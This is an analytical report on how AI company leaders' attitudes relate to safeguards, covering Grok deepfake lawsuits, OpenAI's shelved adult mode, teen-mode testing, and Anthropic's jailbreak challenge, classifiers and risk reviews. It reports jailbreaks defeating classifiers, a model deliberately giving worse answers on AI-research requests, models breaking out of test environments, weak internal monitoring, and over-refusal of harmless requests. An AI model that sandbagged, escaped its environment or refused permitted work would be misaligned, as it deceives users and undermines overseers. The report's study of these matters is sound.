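The AI model may have missed a larger share of cases in the full collection than it did in testing. The researchers tested it on 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it had cleared, and it found about 98% of the true cases. In a sample that small, this probably means it missed one case among the 100 it had cleared. But it had cleared more than 47,000 conversations in the full collection. If 1% of those were also true cases, the researchers overlooked about 470, and the true rate was about 4%.

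Abuse continued throughout the five weeks, usually at a few per cent of image conversations a day, so it was no longer a brief craze. Of the 839 users involved, 170 made more than one request, and they accounted for 56% of cases. The nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, about 34 each, which X could have prevented by banning them. People who make dozens of requests two months after Musk's joke probably have stronger motives than his approval. The joke seems more likely to have influenced the many casual users who tried the tool once or twice in early January, but there is no comparable study of them.

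About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. Musk was also among the public figures whom users targeted most often.

### Baltimore's "public endorsement" claim

Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX under the city's consumer protection law on 24 March 2026. SpaceX had announced in February that it was acquiring xAI. The city argues that Musk's bikini picture "functioned as public endorsement" of Grok's ability to make revealing edits of real people. It says Musk signalled to users through the picture that such edits were "acceptable, humorous, and encouraged", and that the picture served as marketing because it came from the companies' owner.

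Baltimore's complaint contains the clearest legal statement of the idea that a leader's signal can change how users treat a safeguard. As evidence, the city compares about 300,000 images in the nine days before Musk's post with nearly 600,000 a day afterwards. But it also says that abuse had already exploded in November after xAI released Grok 4.1, so the new model is a rival explanation. The city misdates the Center's count of 3 million sexualised images. It says Grok made them in the eleven days after the post, but the count began two days before it.

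Baltimore's main argument is that the companies deceived consumers by advertising rules against non-consensual sexual images while their product was making such images. The city may therefore not need to prove that the post caused the surge, but the owner's laughter could still help to show that the companies did not take those rules seriously.

The city also cites posts from Grok's account in early January as an admission by the companies. The posts mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and described "isolated cases". If the chatbot generated those replies without anyone at xAI approving them, they are poor evidence of what the company knew.

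### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

Other officials focused on Grok itself. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop the images, according to *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), an announcement by the Illinois attorney general. Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as the first by US states over the issue.

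Jay Jones, Virginia's attorney general, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," he said in the lawsuit. His office also accuses SpaceX, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, of promoting Grok and X as safe while failing to protect the people whose pictures Grok altered.

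If Jones is right, users could conclude without Musk's encouragement that xAI would tolerate sexual images, because the company was selling a mode for making them. But the mode had existed since August, so it cannot by itself explain why the surge came at New Year.

Several victims have also sued. In a proposed class action in California, women whose pictures Grok altered say that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Musk is not a defendant in that case. Such a filter would have made the model less able to produce these images however users asked, so the claim concerns engineering decisions xAI made long before Musk's post.

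### The companies' defence

xAI's first public answer was the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". The companies have since pointed to their rules and contested the lawsuits. When X announced the wider block in January, it said that it remained committed to being "a safe platform for everyone". It responded to the Virginia and Oregon suits with a long statement about protecting children, which Harrison Dupré considered far more serious in tone than Musk's early laughter.

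The companies have fought in court over who is responsible and where the cases should be heard. xAI countersued St. Clair almost immediately after learning of her lawsuit. In July 2026 it sued a user over child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). In the California case, a judge refused xAI's request to pause the proceedings or move them to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In November SpaceX's AI business denied liability for fake images of a British lawmaker, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

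Suing a user implies that the user is to blame for the image. Baltimore rejects this in advance, arguing that Grok creates the images because a user types only a few words and the model determines what the finished picture looks like. The user and the companies could both bear some responsibility. A user who asks for a sexual picture of a child intends the harm, but xAI decided whether its model would produce it, and X decided to publish the result automatically.

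These cases could also produce the evidence missing from the public counts. New Mexico's lawsuit revealed the messages about Mark Zuckerberg's views on chatbots, and Musk's companies should have logs of every request, including those Grok refused. Records for 30 December to 2 January, with the exact times of Musk's posts and of any change to the image tools, would show whether the sharp rise in requests began when he posted or earlier.

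## OpenAI's promise of an adult mode for ChatGPT

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults by the end of the year. OpenAI postponed the feature twice and then shelved it. For months, users and staff knew that Altman wanted a looser rule, but the product barely changed. By contrast, Grok was already making sexual images when Elon Musk joked about them.

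### What Altman said

Two months before the promise, Altman had presented restraint as a virtue. The video journalist Cleo Abram asked him for an example of OpenAI resisting a quick way to grow. According to 404 Media, he thought for five seconds and replied, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." But in December 2024, according to the technology site TechYes, he had publicly agreed with users who wanted a "grown-up mode", so the October promise was not a complete reversal.

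Sam Altman announced the adult mode on X on 14 October. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for people with mental health problems, which made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many others. He said the company had since reduced the serious mental health risks and had new tools, so it could safely relax most of the restrictions (MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*). In December, once OpenAI had introduced more age checks, it would allow "erotica for verified adults" (Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*).

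Critics of the plan included the entrepreneur Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. He also said that minors needed significant protection and that ChatGPT would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

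This was a much narrower signal than Musk's attacks on "woke" AI. Altman criticised one group of restrictions and defended others in the same posts, so staff had little reason to think he no longer cared about safeguards in general. OpenAI also announced a council of outside advisers the same day, in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Altman had not warned employees about the erotica post, and its timing frustrated some of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

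### Delays and objections

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman promises erotica for verified adults in December |
| December 2025 | The first target passes, and OpenAI aims for the first quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | The advisory council objects, and OpenAI dismisses a policy executive who had opposed the plan |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch again |
| Late March 2026 | OpenAI shelves the feature indefinitely |
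| September 2026 | There is still no launch date |

All eight members of the council opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them in January. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the adult mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

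OpenAI's own tests gave some basis for the concern about minors. The company planned to estimate users' ages with software that at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million people. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

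Some employees worried about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and users withdrawing from real relationships. The most senior known opponent of adult mode was Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy. OpenAI fired her in early January after a leave of absence, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was "not related to any issue she raised", Landymore reported in Futurism.

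The timing alone cannot show which account is right. Even if OpenAI's explanation is true, colleagues who knew only that she had opposed the plan and lost her job might have become more careful about objecting. The council members could object more safely because their careers did not depend on OpenAI.

Engineers also found it harder than expected to make the models reliably produce sexual content, which OpenAI had trained them to avoid. When engineers trained them on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). This helps explain why Altman's promise had much less effect than Musk's complaints about Grok's politics. xAI could change an answer overnight by editing the system prompt, while OpenAI had to undo part of a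 model's training without losing the limits it wanted to keep.

In early March OpenAI said it was delaying adult mode to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality (Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*). A spokesperson said the company still believed in "treating adults like adults" (eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*). Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature without setting a new date and said it would first research the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment.

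The feature was still on hold in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. No launch had been reported by October 2026, but OpenAI has not publicly abandoned the idea.

### Did staff and advisers overrule the chief executive?

OpenAI said it was waiting so that it could study emotional attachment, one of the council's main objections. This is the best evidence that the advisers had some influence. But the company had heard that objection in January and still planned to launch in early March, so the advice was not enough by itself to make it wait.

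Investors may have mattered more. According to The Next Web, some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT the same week. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) connects all three retreats to a focus on business customers and a possible stock market listing. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar, told Axios he would look at the decision first as "simply a pure business decision". A business motive would also explain the changes to Sora and shopping, which objections to erotica would not.

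It is also unclear whether anyone overruled Altman. He may have changed his mind after seeing the test results, or decided the feature was no longer worth the trouble. His August interview shows he already knew the arguments on both sides. Internal messages from March 2026 could show whether he was still pushing for a launch when others stopped it.

The chief executive's public promise did not determine how strict ChatGPT became, and predictions based on his October posts would have been wrong for at least a year. The objections also show that some staff and advisers kept defending a safeguard after he had called it too restrictive. It is unclear from the reports whether less senior staff became more lenient when they judged individual cases.

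### What users wanted and what they tried

There was demand for a less restricted ChatGPT. On OpenAI's community forum, a thread asking whether new rules meant "NSFW ChatGPT" had more than 94,000 views, while four others under the same tag had fewer than 600 each. The last reply in the popular thread dates from May 2025, so at least some of this interest came before Altman's promise. Views are a poor measure of demand, though, because search engines can send many people to one page.

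Other users were upset when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the older model, and some described lost friendships and romances with the chatbot. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the public announcement might be a way of telling such users "We hear you". If so, these users' complaints had influenced the announcement.

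The promise also gave adults a reason to care about how ChatGPT estimated their age. When OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026, some adults complained that it had treated them as minors, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*. A more cautious threshold identifies more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

None of this evidence includes counts of how often people asked ChatGPT for erotica or tried to jailbreak it into writing some, so it can't show whether the promise affected either. The promise could have increased attempts, because some people may have thought the new rule already applied. It could also have reduced them, because users who expected legitimate access in December had less reason to look for a jailbreak in October. The missed deadline might then have reversed that reduction.

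OpenAI could test these possibilities with its own logs, ideally those from 14 October 2025 until age prediction began in January. It would need to count plain requests for erotica separately from jailbreak attempts, since the promise might raise one and lower the other. It could compare both with requests for something Altman had not promised to allow, such as instructions for making weapons. If those rose too, either people had taken his post as a sign that ChatGPT was becoming looser in general, or something unrelated had increased probing of every kind.

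### The written rules and the model's behaviour

OpenAI had already loosened its written rules eight months before the promise. In February 2025, it relaxed the rules on sexual and violent content in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, as part of a move away from what it called "AI paternalism". The new version allowed models to produce erotica and gore in appropriate contexts but kept an absolute ban on sexual content involving minors.

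Nolan says the new guidelines permitted written erotica in some contexts, while TechYes says OpenAI was still exploring ways to allow it. Both could be right, because a rule can allow erotica in principle while the company is still working out which contexts qualify. OpenAI told Nolan that the adult mode would build on this version of the guidelines.

Altman had publicly supported a grown-up mode about two months before the February revision. His support may have encouraged the staff who wrote the revision, but OpenAI may already have been working on the change. Dated drafts would help to distinguish between these explanations, both here and in the case of Meta's chatbot rules on romance with minors.

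OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in March 2026, the same week it shelved the adult mode. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour and emphasised uses such as health, science, education and work. Axios noted that entertainment was missing from this list but did not report any change to the rules on erotica.

Users were still running into limits on erotic requests in September 2026, 19 months after the Model Spec became more permissive, according to A Crítica. The independent refusal tests described earlier do not show how much those limits changed, because none compared ChatGPT's answers to requests for erotica before and after Altman's promise.

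Outsiders could run such a test fairly easily by sending each new release the prompts OpenAI published, which it had used to evaluate models against the February 2025 rules. OpenAI could have trained later models on these prompts, so researchers would also need a second set that they kept private.

### ChatGPT for Teens

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, the opposite of what he had promised adults. On 18 August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it said had stronger protections. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI planned to move every under-18 it could detect into this version, which would avoid romantic language and not imply that it had feelings. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) reports that the teen version also had tighter limits on self-harm, violence,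 eating disorders and sexual content.

Elgan argues that the launch proves OpenAI could make ChatGPT less harmful to everyone but chooses not to. Altman's defence of adult freedom is a reasonable answer for some of these limits, such as the one on romantic language, but less convincing for others, because an adult with an eating disorder may need protection too.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested whether the protections worked. Its researchers had spent weeks testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers before OpenAI announced the new version, and they repeated many of the same tests after the launch. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Fowler (2026) presents the results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*.

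| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Moving teenagers out of the adult version | About 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week, many with clear signs of a young user, never triggered the switch |
| Alerting parents to a crisis | No alerts on new accounts, even after an hour; four on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations |
| Not encouraging emotional dependence | Answers about friendship were no better than before |
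| Guiding students instead of giving answers | A "Show me the answer" button appeared 43% of the time during study hours set by parents |
| Refusing sexual role-play | ChatGPT refused |
| Encouraging teenagers to talk to a trusted adult | ChatGPT did this more often than before |

Some of ChatGPT's crisis responses got worse after the launch. It named a hotline in 23% of its replies to prompts that clinical reviewers had identified as calling for a crisis resource, down from 33%. It also became less likely to direct users to a particular doctor or mental health specialist, with the rate dropping from 68% to 58%.

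The strength of this evidence depends on how many replies were tested. With 100 replies in each period, a gap as large as the one for hotlines would occur by chance about one time in nine, but with 400 it would be very unlikely to. OpenAI may also have updated the underlying model between the two rounds, in which case the teen version might not have caused the declines. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have distinguished the effect of the teen version from that of a model update.

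These figures do not measure strictness, because a chatbot could refuse every question about self-harm and still fail to mention a hotline. OpenAI may therefore have tightened its limits, as the refusals of sexual role-play suggest, without improving the help teenagers received.

After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. That could explain why only older accounts produced alerts, and new ones produced none during conversations of an hour or less. Fowler replies that the testers also saw failures well after those first hours. The delay is still a weakness, because a parent who links an account during a crisis may assume the alerts already work.

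Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could show that the protections worked. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, as saying that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one on alerts, companionship and homework. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the new version was better at advising users to talk to a trusted adult.

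The failure to recognise teenagers matters most for the adult mode. Testers eventually told ChatGPT repeatedly that they were 13, and it commented on how people develop "at 13", but their accounts remained classified as adult. OpenAI had said that it would treat users as minors whenever it could not confidently confirm their age. It might have required stronger proof of age before unlocking erotica, so these accounts would not necessarily have had access. But if it had relied on the same age estimates, minors would probably have got in, as the council had warned.

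## Anthropic's public backing of its safeguards

Anthropic's leaders regularly praise safeguards in public, so the company can be used to test the effects of public support. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, said that its "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Such praise also helps a company attract investors, customers and staff, so it is weaker evidence of what executives want than a safeguard that costs them money.

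### The 2025 jailbreak challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New classifiers guarded the model, mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne, Anthropic's partner in the challenge, explains in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that participants were looking for a "universal" jailbreak, a single input that would consistently defeat the safeguards.

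Over the week, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. The safeguards held for five days. Four people eventually passed all eight levels, and one of them found a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as truly universal. The company paid $55,000 in prizes.

Anthropic had already tested a prototype privately, offering up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. Willison thought this goal was too narrow, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

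The prototype was robust partly because it refused many requests, including many harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an updated version was about as robust in automated tests but increased refusals by only 0.38%. If that means 0.38 percentage points, the classifiers would refuse about 3,800 more of every million harmless requests. In the automated tests, 86% of artificial jailbreak prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. These figures do not come from the public challenge, so they do not show how often the demonstration model would have refused harmless questions.

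Anthropic's challenge provides poor evidence about uninvited probing. The company had asked people to attack the model, so they had little reason to fear a ban or anyone's disapproval, the two deterrents that a leader's attitude is most likely to affect. Participants could also win money, but the prizes came to only about 18 cents per exchange, so many probably had other motives too. People who want to misuse a chatbot also have good reason to avoid a contest in which the company watches which attacks work.

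Publicity for the filter may still have encouraged people to attack the ordinary Claude. Anthropic could check whether jailbreak attempts on the challenge's subjects rose that week while attempts on other subjects did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). People do probe the models uninvited, but these cases do not show whether Anthropic's pride in its filters made such probing more or less common.

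### Claude Fable 5's stricter filters

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5. Classifiers checked every request for risks related to cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it). If they flagged a request, Fable 5 declined it or passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

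Anthropic admitted that it had set the filters cautiously and they would catch some harmless requests. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a screenshot of Claude switching to the weaker model after basic questions about cancer. It also quotes the company's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

Up to one session in twenty may therefore have involved a switch. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.38% increase reported in 2025, because a session can contain many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and the classifiers flagged requests at random, flagging about 0.26% of requests would give each session a 5% chance of at least one flag. The 5% also includes sessions in which Anthropic was right to flag a request, so it is not an estimate of mistakes.

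A fourth safeguard caused more anger because users could not see it. According to Fortune (2026), Fable 5 would deliberately give worse answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. The company disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document describing its safety tests. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. A test of refusal rates would have missed the safeguard because the model answered these requests instead of refusing them.

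The hidden safeguard also had a commercial use, since the people most likely to ask about building large models include Anthropic's competitors. Silicon Canals noted that the company's own teams worked without the restriction. An executive can easily endorse a safeguard that also slows down rivals, so this one provides little evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

Within days Anthropic apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". It promised to tell users whenever it flagged such a request and to make fewer mistakes on biology. Willison welcomed the disclosure but wanted the company to drop the restriction on AI research altogether. Disclosure alone did not make Fable 5 less strict, because Anthropic could still flag the same requests.

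Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 for a time. AInauten News' *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* (2026) links the suspension to US export restrictions and reports that the model returned in July with stricter safeguards on coding and cybersecurity. Anthropic has since said that it is working to block fewer harmless requests on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company also applied the same kind of model switch to later models. To show that the filters became looser, Anthropic would need to publish the share of harmless requests they flagged in June and in later months.

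The leaders' general support for safeguards cannot explain these changes, because it was much the same before and after each one. User complaints and US government action explain them better. The earlier jump in Claude Opus 4.7's refusals of harmless biology questions is also hard to attribute to executives' public statements. Their attitude may help explain why Anthropic has strict filters, but not how strict the filters are in a given month.

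### Comparisons with other companies

Independent testers had trouble measuring Fable 5, and comparing its refusals with those of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok was harder still. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Others held back their private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

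These are signs of a strict product, but they do not show how it ranks against other models. A fair comparison would have to send every model the same prompts and count refusals and switches separately. Otherwise, Fable 5 could look permissive if a tester counted every reply from Opus 4.8 as an answer, or very strict if the tester counted every switch as a refusal.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their broader safety conduct, not on how often their models refuse. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but not to Anthropic. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, which fits the idea that a leader's contempt for safeguards and poor safety practice go together. Meta fits it less well, since it rose from sixth to fourth after Mark Zuckerberg had attacked the company's restrictions on speech.

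The Index also found that Anthropic was among several companies that once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Mistral's objection that the grades penalise companies that let customers download a model and add their own controls.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company will manage risks as its models become more capable. It once committed Anthropic to slow or stop development, regardless of what competitors did, if the company could not give enough assurance that the risks were under control. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3, in February 2026.

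The main argument for the change is that a company pausing alone would fall behind its rivals without making the world much safer. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warned that weaker commitments speed up the race, which then gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. Both arguments could be right, because a pause by one company might achieve little even if a general retreat from such promises would make every company less cautious.

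Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was less surprised. She said Anthropic had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already cause, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

Anthropic still slowed down voluntarily after losing the commitment. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both reported slowing some of their training.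 Since OpenAI reacted in much the same way, the incidents probably explain these pauses better than anything distinctive about Anthropic's leaders.

### Why employees objected

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company's leaders probably attracted some of them by expressing concern about AI in public, just as Elon Musk's warnings helped attract Devin Kim to xAI. Employees recruited this way have more reason to leave if they think the company has stopped acting on what it said.

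Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In an interview with Axios, he said that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, so it is unlikely that he was exaggerating for financial gain.

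Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). A senior safety employee at xAI seems unlikely to say this in public, given the former colleague's advice to survive by "shutting up". Perhaps employees feel safer raising concerns that their chief executive has also raised. But Hubinger is a prominent researcher who could easily find another job, so his example doesn't show how free junior staff feel.

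Nolan's other sources, three former employees and two people familiar with the company, said Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Neither these accounts nor Coxon's posts cover the staff who review Claude's conversations, so they don't show whether anyone enforced the usage policy less strictly.

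### What METR found in the private evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen evidence about Anthropic's safeguards that the public has not. In March 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions that pursue aims the model's developers did not intend, was "very low but not negligible" (METR, 2026). However, it found several weak steps in the company's argument and said that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident.

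By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and again thought the company was probably right. But they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

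Readers of an internal version of the report thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version. This matters for judging whether the company's praise for its safeguards matches its practice, since outsiders who trusted the published report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

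METR described the review as relatively lightweight, and its reviewers relied only on Anthropic's report. Much of the monitoring covers Anthropic's own use of its models, so its weaknesses do not mean that the filters on customers' requests were equally weak. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

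Anthropic also disclosed its own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, points to an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, that AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. The executives' support for safeguards evidently did not ensure that staff noticed when one was missing. A jailbreak contest would not have helped either, because participants attack the demonstration the company gives them and cannot see whether it applies the same protection everywhere else.

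In November METR reviewed a different part of the report, with much more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

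### The MisAnthropic Statement and Anthropic's replies

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

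Dario Amodei had answered similar criticisms in October, in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies. The replies below come from Mowshowitz's account of that exchange.

| Charge in the November statement | Amodei's earlier reply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but races to build it first | A company can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier |
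| It has weakened its safety pledges | The policy changes were necessary for flexibility |
| It has lobbied for self-serving regulation | It played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version |

Amodei also conceded that Anthropic could have handled some matters better. One was a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Another was a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a "misconfiguration", which the company later withdrew. But he pointed to decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as its strong biological safeguards. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases.

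The first charge is the hardest to settle with evidence, because Amodei's defence depends on what rivals would do if Anthropic fell behind. The second is plainly true of the pause commitment, though the statement says Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is a poor description of a change that the press covered. The lobbying record is mixed, since Anthropic supported SB 53 but also proposed overriding other state laws.

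The number of signatures adds little to these arguments. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include both safety researchers and people who want to build AI as fast as possible, so they probably have different reasons for objecting. Some also have links to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, advised xAI on safety.

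### How far the words matched the practice

Anthropic's practice matched its public support for safeguards most closely in Claude's filters, which it kept even though they annoyed paying customers and made the product harder to test. It matched less closely where a safeguard would have restricted the company's own research. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if other companies did not, and its internal monitoring was apparently weaker than outsiders could tell. Customers, who can notice and complain about a refusal, cannot see whether anyone is monitoring the agents inside the company.

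Cotra argues that even independent auditors would struggle to verify much of this. Companies do not make standard safety claims that others can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can also do well on a safety test because it learned in training to pass the test.

Anthropic could fill other gaps more easily by publishing the number of jailbreak attempts on Claude each week and the share of flagged requests that reviewers later judged harmless. It could also let an auditor compare the staff's decisions on the same past cases before and after the February 2026 policy change.

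## What people who jailbreak models respond to

AI companies don't publish how often people try to jailbreak their models, so the best evidence about what prompts these attempts comes from jailbreakers themselves. They talk mostly about curiosity, fun and wanting something a chatbot has refused to give. They rarely mention executives, but researchers have not systematically asked them about executives.

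### Curiosity, fun and a complaint about Sam Altman

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They started with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants included senior scientists, students, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm.

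Most of the people who attacked models did it in their own time because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Many were curious about what a model would do, or worried about what might happen if nobody exposed its weaknesses. Some did it professionally or hoped a company would hire them. Many also liked the attention, including one whose ChatGPT joke reached about 100,000 people on Twitter.

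One participant named an executive, Sam Altman, and did not want him "going around like he is now", believing that he knew how to keep ever more powerful AI under control. The participant hoped to show the public that such systems "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent. This is the clearest example in this research of an executive's confidence giving someone a reason to jailbreak a model, but the participant objected to Altman's general confidence, not to a boast that a particular filter worked. The same participant did not much care whether an AI said racist things.

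Censorship apparently came up too. It was one of 265 labels the researchers attached to interview passages, but they did not include it in their final list of motives.

These interviews show which motives exist but not how common they are. The researchers looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, all of whom denied wanting to do harm. Someone using jailbreaks for fraud would be unlikely to agree to an interview or admit to the fraud.

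### Wanting a particular result

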